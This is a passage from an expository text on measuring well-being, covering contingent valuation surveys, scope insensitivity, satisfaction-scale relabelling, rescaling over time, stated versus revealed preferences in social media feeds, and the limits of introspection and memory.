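The result depends on three further conditions. The question must offer a simple yes or no at a stated price. The authorities must be able to make her pay if the project goes ahead, whatever she answered. And her answer must not affect later offers, or she might say no at $40 in the hope of a lower price next year. Carson and Groves showed that a survey meeting these conditions gives people the same incentives as a binding referendum. Their analysis also explains why other kinds of survey go wrong.

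| Subject of the survey | What a yes does | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| A possible charity appeal | Encourages the appeal, without obliging anyone to give | People overstate what they would give |
| A possible new product | Encourages a firm to sell it, without obliging anyone to buy | People overstate their interest |
| A product already on sale | Suggests that customers accept the price | People understate their interest |

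The life-satisfaction question has no price attached, so nothing in it discourages people from exaggerating to sway a decision. A well-designed referendum question gives them more reason to answer truthfully. But that incentive doesn't help if they don't know what a river is worth to them, and critics of contingent valuation think people usually don't know.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

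In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta how much their households would pay, in higher prices, for wire nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. About 400 people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 400 read 20,000, and the rest 200,000. Willingness to pay did not increase with the number of birds.

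This is the best-known example of insensitivity to scope. In a second experiment, on oil spills, people offered no more to reduce the effects of all spills than of small ones alone. When Desvousges and colleagues asked some people whether their household would pay $1,000 a year, 34 per cent said yes, but only 3 per cent of those who had to name their own figure named $1,000 or more.

Exxon had hired the team, expecting Alaska to use a survey in court. Carson, who led the economic side of the government's damage assessment, had an interest in the opposite result. He points out that the questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. He argues that a professional ecologist might also have seen little difference between these losses. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey in a mall with losses of 1 and 10 per cent, people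 offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss.

This reply weakens the bird study but does not fully answer it. Someone who cares about individual birds has a hundred times as much reason to save 200,000 as 2,000, and even someone who cares only about the population should prefer to prevent a 2 per cent loss rather than a smaller one. Carson has better evidence in the 30 tests he reviewed in 1997 in which people offered more for the larger good. In two large face-to-face surveys, one on pollution off Los Angeles and one on a conservation zone in Australia, they offered almost twice as much. These tests refute the claim that people always ignore scope, but they do not show that people respond to it by the right amount, because nobody knows how much more the larger good is worth to them.

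*An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (1999), by Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, suggests another explanation, which is that people answering hypothetical questions use dollars to express an attitude, much as they might use a rating scale. The thought of an oil-soaked bird upsets people about equally whether the number of birds is 2,000 or 200,000, so they name similar sums. The many shoppers who agreed to pay $1,000 may likewise have wanted to say that they cared about oil spills. If so, we can learn from the answers how strongly people feel about an issue, but very little about what they would give up for it.

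### Hopeless or practical?

The year after the mall surveys appeared, a panel appointed by the US government cautiously approved contingent valuation. In their *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that good studies could serve as the starting point for assessing damages in court. They also recommended that every study done for litigation include a test of scope.

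Two decades later, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published opposing verdicts in the same issue. In "Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless", Hausman (2012) named three problems that he thought research had failed to solve: hypothetical bias, insensitivity to scope, and the large gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to lose it. He concluded that people were "essentially inventing their answers on the fly", and that the surveys should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solved these problems.

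The nurse might pay $50 to save a local wood but want $500 in compensation for losing it. Carson replies that standard theory predicts a large gap between paying and accepting when money cannot buy a good substitute, and that the gap is about as large in markets as in surveys. He makes a similar reply to the charge that the values of two parts of a good often fail to add up to the value of the whole. In one experiment, students' values for coffee and pizza did not add up either. Finally, he argues that if the government ignores surveys, it will in effect value the wood at zero, which he thinks is almost never right.

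Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, replied to Hausman that the debate was still open and that his critique was too selective to justify dismissing the method. The disagreement is partly about what surveys are for, since a court that orders a company to pay $3 billion needs a much more accurate figure than a ministry deciding whether a project is plainly worth its cost.

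Carson's comparisons with markets show that surveys are not uniquely unreliable, but if people are also inconsistent about coffee and pizza, their purchases are not a reliable measure of utility either. And when someone offers $50 for a wood she will never visit, she may be acting for others, as the nurse did when she took the job for her children, so the offer may reveal little about her own welfare.

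### A preference is also a forecast

A healthy person asked to put a value on 10 years of back pain has to imagine living with it. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people overestimate how long bad events will upset them, because they overlook how readily they come to terms with disappointment. In one study, academics awaiting a decision on tenure, a permanent post, expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years. Among academics whose cases had already been decided, those refused tenure were about as happy as those who received it.

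If people make the same mistake about illness, the nurse may give up too many years to avoid it. Perhaps she would accept 7 healthy years in place of 10 with back pain, but would insist on 8.5 after living with the pain. Her first answer accurately reports what she wants now, but she overestimates how bad the pain will be. Such errors may be one reason patients often rate their illness as less severe than the public does.

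In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues objected to how psychologists had measured these errors. Researchers often asked people to predict how they would feel if a particular event happened, and later asked how happy they were in general. Someone predicting how she will feel about being refused tenure thinks about the refusal, but when a researcher later asks how happy she is, she may be thinking about her weekend. The two answers can differ widely even if she predicted her feelings about the refusal perfectly. Levine and colleagues found that people forecast more accurately when both questions were about the event. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that the error also appeared in studies without this mismatch. Some of the remaining gap between forecasts and later reports may also arise because people misreport their later feelings, even though their forecasts were correct.

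The objection suggests that people are better at forecasting than they seemed, but it only partly defends their choices. If the nurse correctly predicts how much she will mind her back pain whenever she thinks about it, but forgets how seldom she will think about it, she will still give up too much to avoid it. A hedonist would therefore prefer to ask people who have the illness. A desire theorist could also discount her answer, arguing that she would want something different if she knew what the illness was like.

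### Asking instead of watching

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Social media is a good place to test whether they are right, because companies observe billions of small choices and use them to decide what to show next. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or linger for two minutes.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets from the accounts of 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they took the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

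Readers rated the engagement tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, a very small difference. They rated the political tweets that the algorithm selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets expressed much more anger and left readers angrier too. Yet Twitter had found in experiments that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Time on the site was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, especially in politics.

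Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. Users wanted these tweets more, since that was how the researchers had picked them. Their emotional reactions are better evidence. The tweets they said they wanted left them happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement tweets did. But the same people rated the same tweets in one sitting, and nobody used the new feed for a week to see whether they liked it.

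Observing behaviour may work less well here because someone scrolling through a feed may stop at an insult before she has decided anything, whereas the medical students spent months ranking hospitals. Behaviour is good evidence of preference when people have thought about what they are doing, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

Asking people what they want also has a drawback. The re-ranked feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. Users apparently wanted this, which raises the question, as racist preferences do, of whether every stated preference should count.

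Newer studies partly support asking people what they prefer. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with unreliable sources. When participants designed a feed for an imaginary user, they considered it better and more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But the researchers selected people whose behaviour differed from what they said they wanted, so we cannot infer from the study how common such gaps are.

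How researchers ask seems to matter as well. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who were interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline feed 29 per cent of the time. Those who described what they wanted in a structured form showed no clear preference for the resulting feed. An interview may help people work out what they want, which they must already know to fill in a form.

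Even so, people leave a lot out when they list their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 news readers had listed with the stories they clicked on. For 77 per cent of them, the list included the category they read most. But the average overlap between the listed categories and the most-read ones was only 0.23, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical lists. A feed built from such a list would omit much of what these readers chose to open, though we can't tell from the lists or the clicks whether they would have missed it.

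## Does a seven mean the same for everyone, and the same next year?

Anyone who averages satisfaction scores makes up to three assumptions. The steps on the scale must be equal, so that a rise from 3 to 4 is as large a gain in satisfaction as a rise from 7 to 8. Different people must use the scale the same way, so that our nurse and her neighbour are equally satisfied if both answer 7. And each person must keep using it the same way over time, so that the nurse is as satisfied when she answers 7 this year as when she answers 7 next year. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. The nurse might space her numbers evenly and never change how she uses the scale, but still rate her life more harshly than her neighbour would rate the same life.

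Some comparisons need only two of the assumptions. A study that follows the same people from year to year largely doesn't need different people's answers to be comparable. A survey that compares two groups in a single month doesn't need each person's answers to be consistent over time. A chart of national happiness over fifty years needs all three assumptions.

### Equal steps

Economists call a scale cardinal if equal steps stand for equal amounts, and ordinal if the numbers show only which amount is larger. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that someone who knows only the order of the answers can conclude almost nothing about which of two groups is happier on average.

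Suppose a survey offers three answers, scored 1 for "not too happy", 2 for "pretty happy" and 3 for "very happy". In group A, 40 per cent answer 1 and 60 per cent answer 3. Everyone in group B answers 2. Group A's average is 2.2 and group B's is 2, so group A leads. But we know only that "pretty happy" lies somewhere between the other two. If it is much closer to "very happy", 2.5 would be a better label for it, and group B would then lead by 2.5 to 2.2, even though nobody has changed an answer.

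The order depends on the steps because 60 per cent of group A are one step above group B and 40 per cent are one step below:

A's lead = 0.6 × upper step − 0.4 × lower step.

Group A's lead disappears when the lower step is 1.5 times as large as the upper one. If nobody in group A had answered below 2, no relabelling could have put group B ahead.

Comparing medians avoids the problem. The middle person in group A answers 3 and the middle person in group B answers 2, so A stays ahead whatever label we give to 2. The drawback is that group A's median would still be 3 even if a government moved all of the unhappy 40 per cent from 1 to 2.

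Almost any average can therefore change places with another in principle, but some relabellings are far-fetched. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, proposed a measure of how far a relabelling departs from equal steps:

C = standard deviation of the gaps between labels ÷ largest standard deviation those gaps could have.

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. In the example, the two groups tie when the middle label is 2.2. The gaps then take up 60 and 40 per cent of the scale, and C is 0.2. A middle label of 2.5 gives a C of 0.5.

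To find out which values are realistic, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in April 2026 to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Each person then spaced out a set of sliders, one for each number, to show how she had understood the scale. Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, C averaged about 0.17, after a correction for people who had left sliders near their random starting positions. About 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5.

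An average of 0.17 is not trivial, since random positions would produce about 0.3. People may also have had no particular spacing in mind before they saw the sliders. Other methods gave similar results, which is better evidence. When people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, the average heights at each rating implied a C of 0.14. The same method with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some people to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's, which gave 0.12. Evidence from height applies to satisfaction only if people use both scales in the same way, but these methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement makes very uneven steps unlikely.

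### What survives relabelling

Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the analyses in 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, which contain more than 28,000 estimates. For about 60 per cent of the estimates, some relabelling would reverse the sign. If only relabellings with a C of about 0.2 or less are allowed, the figure falls to about 25 per cent.

Both percentages exaggerate the threat to what the papers concluded. About 81 per cent of the estimates belong to control variables that the papers never printed, and an estimate close to zero changes sign easily. Plausible relabellings reversed almost none of the statistically significant results on which the papers based their conclusions. However, about 85 per cent of results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under a plausible relabelling, although the direction of the effect usually stayed the same. Other survey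 research has the same problem. In the five top economics journals, some relabelling could reverse 41 per cent of estimates about well-being, compared with 56 per cent for attitudes to risk and 58 per cent for trust.

The size of one effect relative to another is much less secure, and prices like the one for a quiet street depend on it. Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated such a price for unemployment, using answers to the Cantril ladder from 1.2 million Americans. Unemployment lowered the score by 0.662 points, and a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income raised it by 0.402. The ratio is about 1.65, so to make up for unemployment a person would need extra income equal to

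e^1.65 − 1 ≈ 4.2 times what she has.

At the median income of $54,000, that is about $226,000 a year. With C at 0.2, the figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000.

This sample was large and its ratio was fairly stable, but across the nine published papers that included both unemployment and household income, plausible relabellings gave average ratios from about 2 to 5. Because income enters as a logarithm, a ratio of 2 implies compensation of about 6 times a person's income and a ratio of 5 implies about 147 times, which is too wide a range for any government to base a payment on.

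The ratio between two variables' effects depends on how the scale is spaced, because the variables can affect different parts of it. If losing a job mostly moves people among the low numbers, while extra income mostly moves them among the high ones, then widening the low steps makes unemployment look worse and income look less valuable. Each effect keeps its direction, but the estimated income needed to make up for losing a job rises a great deal.

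Bond and Lang also noted that people who give the same answer may not be equally satisfied. One person who answers 7 may have nearly said 8, and another may have nearly said 6. Liu and Netzer proposed in 2023 that researchers use response times to tell them apart. People take longer to decide when their satisfaction is close to the border between two answers, so a quick "very happy" suggests someone well above the border. If group A's "very happy" answers come quickly and group B's slowly, group A is probably happier than the percentages alone suggest. Some people read slowly, so researchers need to interpret the times carefully. Differences among people who give the same answer may matter little on longer scales. When Kaiser and Lepinteur collected both whole-number and continuous answers about life satisfaction, the two led to nearly identical estimates.

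### Larger steps and more important steps

Suppose a ministry can raise one person from 2 to 3 or two people from 7 to 8, and voters think these equally good. They may believe that the step from 2 to 3 is twice as large a gain in welfare. Alternatively, they may believe that all the steps are equal but that a gain matters twice as much when it goes to someone badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. In general,

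value of a step = welfare gained × moral weight on each unit of welfare.

We can infer only the product from the voters' choice, and it is 2 either way. How people use the scale is a fact about the people answering, whereas priority for the worse-off is a moral judgement that we would still have to make even if we could measure satisfaction directly.

A ministry that confuses the size of the steps on the scale with voters' concern for the worst-off can count that concern twice. Suppose the voters' choice shows that they want the step from 2 to 3 to count twice as much as the step from 7 to 8. If the ministry takes this as evidence that low steps are larger, it will stretch the scale to make the lower step count double. If it then doubles the weight on gains to the worst-off because voters care about them, the lower step will count four times as much as the higher one.

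The slider task reduces this problem by asking people how they spaced the numbers when rating their own lives, rather than whom they would help. It may not remove the problem, because someone who thinks relieving misery is urgent could space the low numbers further apart to express that view.

### One person's seven and another's

The sliders cannot show whether the nurse's 7 equals her neighbour's, because the task fixed the two ends of the line for everyone. Both women may space their numbers evenly but have very different lives in mind for 0 and 10.

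In 1988, Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to attach ages to labels running from "young" to "old". People divided the span of life into five equal intervals of about 15 years, although nobody had told them to. If people treat satisfaction in the same way, an answer of 7 means "seven-tenths of the way from the worst life I have in mind to the best". The steps on the scale would then be equal, but whether two people's answers are comparable would depend on which lives each has in mind. The nurse may be thinking of the other nurses on her ward, and her neighbour may be thinking of people on television.

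Researchers try to correct for this by asking everyone to rate something that is the same for all of them. In a vignette study, people rate short descriptions of imaginary lives as well as their own. Suppose the nurse gives two described lives 3 and 7, while her neighbour gives them 5 and 7. Each point on the neighbour's scale is then worth two on the nurse's. If both give their own lives a 6, the neighbour's answer converts to

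3 + 2 × (6 − 5) = 5

on the nurse's scale, so the nurse is the more satisfied of the two.

The conversion can change rankings. When Angelini and colleagues used vignettes in 2014 to adjust life-satisfaction scores from ten European countries, Denmark fell from first place to fifth. But its accuracy depends on both women picturing the described lives in the same way, and on each rating a stranger's life by the standard she uses for her own. If the neighbour rates a poor man's life generously because she thinks money matters little, she is disagreeing with the nurse about what makes a life good. The correction would treat this as a difference in how she uses the scale and lower her score.

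In 2023, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed a broader set of calibration questions for the same purpose. Their model lets people differ in how high they place their answers and how far they spread them, but treats the steps between points on the scale as equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite this work as evidence that how a person uses scales is a stable trait that carries over from one subject to another. If so, researchers can calibrate a person's answers with questions about neutral matters, on which people have less reason to disagree.

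Differences in how people use the scale distort a comparison of averages only when one group marks more harshly than the other. In the slider survey, age, sex, income and similar characteristics explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in how unevenly people spaced their numbers. This suggests that uneven spacing doesn't distort comparisons between such groups much, but the result doesn't cover what people mean by the ends of the scale, where differences between countries or generations are most likely.

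### The same person, years later

In 2013, Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet described what a person must do to answer a satisfaction question: decide which parts of her life to consider, rank her life against others she might have lived, and fit that ranking to the scale. She may do any of these differently next time. The nurse might think about work in June and about her family in December. Or she might move to a richer city, see how well people can live, and raise her idea of a 10. Her satisfaction could then improve while her score stayed the same. This change in what the numbers mean is called rescaling.

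In 2015, Stillman and colleagues reported on Tongans who had entered a lottery for the right to move to New Zealand. A few years after the lottery, those who won had much higher real incomes than those who lost. Yet when both groups placed themselves on a ladder running from the poorest people to the rich, the migrants stood no higher. When asked where they had stood in Tonga, the migrants put themselves about three-quarters of a rung below their current position. They apparently knew they had gained, but were now using a ladder that extended to higher incomes.

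The same issue arises for whole countries. Richard Easterlin observed that people in richer countries report more satisfaction, but that average satisfaction in a country tends to stay flat over decades of economic growth. On his own explanation of this paradox, people's aspirations rise with their incomes and they really do feel no better. Rescaling offers another explanation, in which people feel better but mark more harshly. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, wrote the two explanations as

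rising aspirations: score = f(h(c, a))

rescaling: score = f(h(c), a)

where c is a person's circumstances, a is her aspirations, h is the satisfaction she feels and f is her reporting function. In the upper line, aspirations change what she feels. In the lower one, they change only how she reports it. Both can produce exactly the same flat series of scores.

Prati and Senik used survey answers to see what the series would look like under rescaling. Gallup and others had asked Americans at intervals since 1959 which step of the Cantril ladder they stood on five years earlier. People answer on their current scale, so if they remember well, any difference from the scores given five years earlier shows how the scale has moved.

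In 1959–63, Americans put their lives at 6.59 on average. In 1964–68, they put their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92. The same lives had lost 0.67 points, of which Prati and Senik attributed 0.12 to faulty memory. The remaining 0.55 was their estimate of how far the scale had shifted. People in 1964–68 rated their current lives at 6.81, which was therefore worth 6.81 + 0.55 = 7.36 on the earlier scale. If the whole scale simply slides up or down, adding up these shifts gives

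corrected score = current score + Σ (earlier score − later memory of it − m),

where m is the memory bias. If instead the bottom of the scale stays put and only the top moves, the correction multiplies the scores by a ratio.

| United States | 1959–63 | 1979–83 | 2004–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 6.59 | 6.57 | 7.11 |
| Corrected, whole scale moves | 6.59 | 9.63 | 12.68 |
| Corrected, only the top moves | 6.59 | 10.75 | 17.21 |

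On these figures, satisfaction roughly doubled or rose by a factor of more than 2.5, depending on the version, while real income per head nearly tripled. The paradox disappears, but the result is hard to believe in full. Both versions put the average American above 10 by the late 1980s, and a 10 stood for the best possible life as people imagined it in 1959. Prati and Senik regard both the flat series and the corrected one as implausible extremes, and think there was probably some rescaling and some real adaptation.

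Their method can also lower scores. Ukrainians rated their lives 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion. But when asked in 2023 to rate their lives five years earlier, they gave a 6.56. The correction lowers the 2023 score to 3.26 if only the top of the scale moved, or 2.66 if the whole scale did. The war more plausibly lowered people's standards for a good life than left them as satisfied as before, though the two surveys questioned different people and the war affected some regions more than others.

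Many people say their standards change. In an American survey in 2024, 42 per cent said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, and 20 per cent said it was lower. 30 per cent reported no change at either end of the scale.

### Does the correction measure rescaling or memory?

Prati and Senik showed that corrected scores fit other evidence better than ordinary scores do. They interviewed 990 people in Britain in 2023 and again in 2024, asking whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. The replies correlated at 0.34 with the change in people's ordinary scores, but at 0.60 with the change in corrected scores when the correction allowed the whole scale to move. Events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained about 10 per cent of the variation in corrected changes, but only 3 per cent in ordinary ones.

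This comparison is biased towards the corrected scores. When the whole scale moves, the corrected change is today's score minus today's memory of last year's score, apart from a constant. Someone who believes she has had a good year will give last year a low score and also say that she is more satisfied now, so the two answers would agree even if her belief were false. The ordinary change is also affected by her mood on two different days, so it would fit other evidence less well even if nobody's scale ever moved.

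The American result depends most on the 0.12 estimate of memory bias. It comes from 1,647 Americans who rated their lives in January 2024 and, two weeks later, tried to recall where they had stood. People's use of the scale should hardly change in two weeks, so the 0.12 by which their recollections fell short is a reasonable estimate of how much people mark down the recent past. But the historical surveys asked about a time five years earlier, so Prati and Senik had to assume that the average error is the same over both intervals. To check this, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their monthly income from one and two years before, and the average error did not differ between the two.

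I don't think income is a close enough parallel. People can work out an old salary from a payslip or the job they had at the time, but nobody keeps a record of how satisfied they were. People also tend to believe that life gets better, so they may infer that they were less satisfied in the past. That belief can distort memories much more over five years than over two weeks. Easterlin thought that people asked about the past judge their old circumstances by their present aspirations. If he was right, the memory error would grow whenever incomes grew, and anyone applying the correction would mistake it for rescaling.

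When the whole scale moves, the differences between earlier scores and later memories add up to about 6.7 points over nine five-year intervals, or 0.74 for each. A memory bias of 0.74 per interval would cancel the entire correction by 2008. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.60 and found that the corrected series still rose, but at 0.60 it ends at about 8.4 instead of 12.7. A bias of 0.74 is about six times what they measured over two weeks, and a five-year interval is 130 times as long.

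A better check would use something that people judge for themselves and expect to improve, and that has also been measured objectively on a fixed scale. Physical fitness might work, if researchers had measured it five years earlier. Without such a check, the correction to the 2008 score could be anything from zero to about ten points.

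## How well can people tell how their own lives are going?

People answering a question about last year rely on memory, and people answering a question about today have to notice how they feel. They can misremember or misread their feelings without any motive, which distinguishes these mistakes from self-deception.

Suppose our nurse carries a beeper for 100 days and notes how she feels whenever it sounds. Each evening she also says, with 90 per cent confidence, whether she felt better at work or at home that day. Her evening answers match her notes on 65 days. Her mistakes are noise if the other 35 answers favour work about as often as home, and bias if nearly all of them favour home. Either way, she is also miscalibrated, because her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 25 percentage points. A colleague who was right on 65 days and said she was 65 per cent sure would be no more accurate,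 but she would know when to look for other evidence.

Survey averages cannot reveal miscalibration, because a confident but mistaken 7 looks like any other 7.

### Feelings that go unnoticed

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that even calm and careful people make large mistakes about their own current experience, which Descartes thought we could not doubt even if we doubted the whole external world. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He honestly looks for anger, finds none and tells her so. He is wrong, as he says he usually is in such cases, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. He also asks whether joy always feels the same, and whether people feel it in the head or in the body. Most of us find these questions hard to answer, although we have all felt joy many times.

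Schwitzgebel's clearest example comes from vision. Most people believe they see a wide area sharply at once, perhaps a square foot of a desk. A person can test this by drawing a playing card without looking at it, holding it at arm's length to one side, and moving it slowly inwards while staring straight ahead. The card has to come almost to the centre before the person can tell a jack from a queen. We see fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel suggests that people miss this because whenever they wonder whether part of the scene is clear, they look straight at it, which makes it clear. He concedes that the card directly tests only what people can see, and that their experience could be richer than that.

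Checking a feeling may change it in a similar way. *The experience and meta awareness of pleasure* describes a study in which more than 1,000 people reported their experiences during the day. Many of their most pleasant moments came when they were absorbed in a difficult task, and people that absorbed have no attention left to notice that they are happy. If the nurse stops to ask whether she is enjoying her work, she is no longer absorbed in it.

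Haybron argues in *Do we know how happy we are?* that moods in particular can greatly affect the quality of our experience without our being able to detect them. He describes living with a refrigerator that whines so often you stop hearing it. When the motor cuts out, you notice the silence, and then a headache, and realise that the noise had been making you miserable. If the nurse has been tense for years, she might leave the tension out of her answer for the same reason. Surveys would then understate the harm done by long-standing problems compared with new ones, because people notice a change more easily than a constant condition.

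Two philosophers who think pleasure and pain depend on our attitudes towards our sensations have replied. Fred Feldman holds that the noise was not part of your experience until it began to change, so you overlooked nothing unpleasant and a hedonist has no error to correct. Chris Heathwood thinks you must have been faintly aware of the noise all along, or you could not have noticed it stop. If he is right, the noise was unpleasant and your report would have missed it. The headache gives some support to Haybron, but it may not have hurt until you noticed it.

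Several writers quoted in *Affective Ignorance* (2009), including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, deny that unconscious emotions exist. Haybron can accept this, because the nurse may consciously feel tense without recognising the feeling as tension, much as someone can hear a wrong note and know only that the music sounds bad.

### Evidence only the nurse has

A nurse can feel her own headache, while her colleagues can only see her frown. She also knows what she is worrying about and what she plans to do tomorrow. Even Schwitzgebel grants that some judgements about experience are hard to get wrong, such as that a nearby red object in good light looks red. The nurse's judgement that she has a severe toothache is surely similar. His examples of people misjudging their experience are most convincing for mild or complicated feelings and least convincing for intense ones.

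Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, warn against confusing two activities that are both called introspection, attending to an experience and judging that it is an experience of a certain kind. The nurse could be good at attending to her feelings and bad at classifying them. A survey depends on her classifying them, because she has to do so before she can tick a box marked "worried" or "sad".

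Skidelsky (2014) thinks people are probably reliable but not infallible judges of their own happiness, partly because happiness also shows in behavior. He adds that we can call them reliable only if we have some other way of telling how happy they are. We also need one to call them unreliable. Schwitzgebel can say he was wrong about the dishes only because he trusts his wife's reading of his face. What people say about their feelings is therefore one kind of evidence among several. For most feelings it is still the best we have, because many never show in the face.

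### Reasons people invent

People do much worse when they explain their feelings and choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

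In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, they were more likely than other students to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share giving the expected word rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students who had memorised the pairs could remember them, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

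People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside rated it no lower than others did, but 55 per cent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a cause pick one that seems plausible, as an outsider would, rather than observing it in themselves. In one study, students read a passage from a novel and said how much one description had added to its emotional impact. Other students, who had read the passage without the description, guessed how much it would have added. The two groups gave very similar answers, and both were wrong, because the description made no measurable difference.

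This account also explains why people can be confident and mistaken at once. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that we feel certain of a cause when it is easy to notice and sounds plausible, whether or not it had any effect. If the nurse is sure that her pay is why she answered 7 and not 8, her certainty may come from the common belief that pay matters.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and explained a choice they had not made, an effect known as choice blindness. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson and colleagues observed that psychologists had constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's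 article but had set up no research programme to continue it.

Choice blindness is a problem for stated preferences in particular, because a fluent explanation does not show that someone had the preference before she was asked. But choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to anyone, and a nurse would notice if a hospital gave her the job she had turned down.

### Reasons people get right

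Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the different objection that the stocking study is about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. A shopper may know that she felt each pair and settled on the last one without knowing why it appealed to her. This distinction defends introspection, but it does little to help a ministry that wants to know what makes people satisfied.

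*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that people can report accurately on themselves. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes described by nine features, such as size and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when participants chose between films instead of homes.

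About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Among the rest, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers did worse than the choosers, so the choosers must have known something that their choices alone did not reveal.

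The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues showed people a list of every feature and questioned them straight afterwards. Size is also an obvious reason to choose a home, while position is not an obvious reason to choose a pair of stockings. The causes of a person's satisfaction with life are more like the position of the stockings, since nobody gives her a list of them and some have been affecting her for years.

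Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions and evaluations. So someone who rates their life a 7 can be wrong about the reasons for that rating even if the rating is accurate.

### A worse episode remembered as better

Memory introduces errors of its own. The peak-end rule puts the neglect of duration in the colonoscopy and cold-water studies into a simple formula:

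remembered pain = (worst moment + last moment) ÷ 2.

Suppose a dentist treats the nurse for three minutes, and her pain on a scale from 0 to 10 is 2, then 5, then 8. If she remembers a visit as the average of its worst and last minutes, she remembers this one as (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8. Another visit starts the same way but lasts two minutes longer, with pain at 5 and then 3, and she remembers it as (8 + 3) ÷ 2 = 5.5. The second visit contained more pain in total, 23 units compared with 15, but she remembers it as milder and would choose to repeat it rather than the first.

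In 2003 Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman reported a trial of this idea with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes after finishing, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, while the others rated it 4.9. The effect was in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the dentist example, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

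We should also be careful about applying these findings to a year or a marriage. Someone looking back on a year can use facts as well as remembered feelings, such as how often she was ill. She may also care about how the year went as a whole, not only about the sum of its moments. But if she wants to know how much of the year was unpleasant, the studies suggest she will give too little weight to long stretches of mild discomfort.

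### Remembering last year

Prati and Senik (2020), in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, tested memory over longer periods. Every year the British Household Panel Survey asked people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7 and then to say whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. They compared the second answer with the actual change in ratings, using 111,894 answers from about 20,000 people. The table gives the percentage of all answers in each combination of reported and actual change.

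| What people said | Score had fallen | Score was the same | Score had risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less satisfied | 8.3 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| About the same | 15.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| More satisfied | 4.4 | 12.1 | 8.8 |

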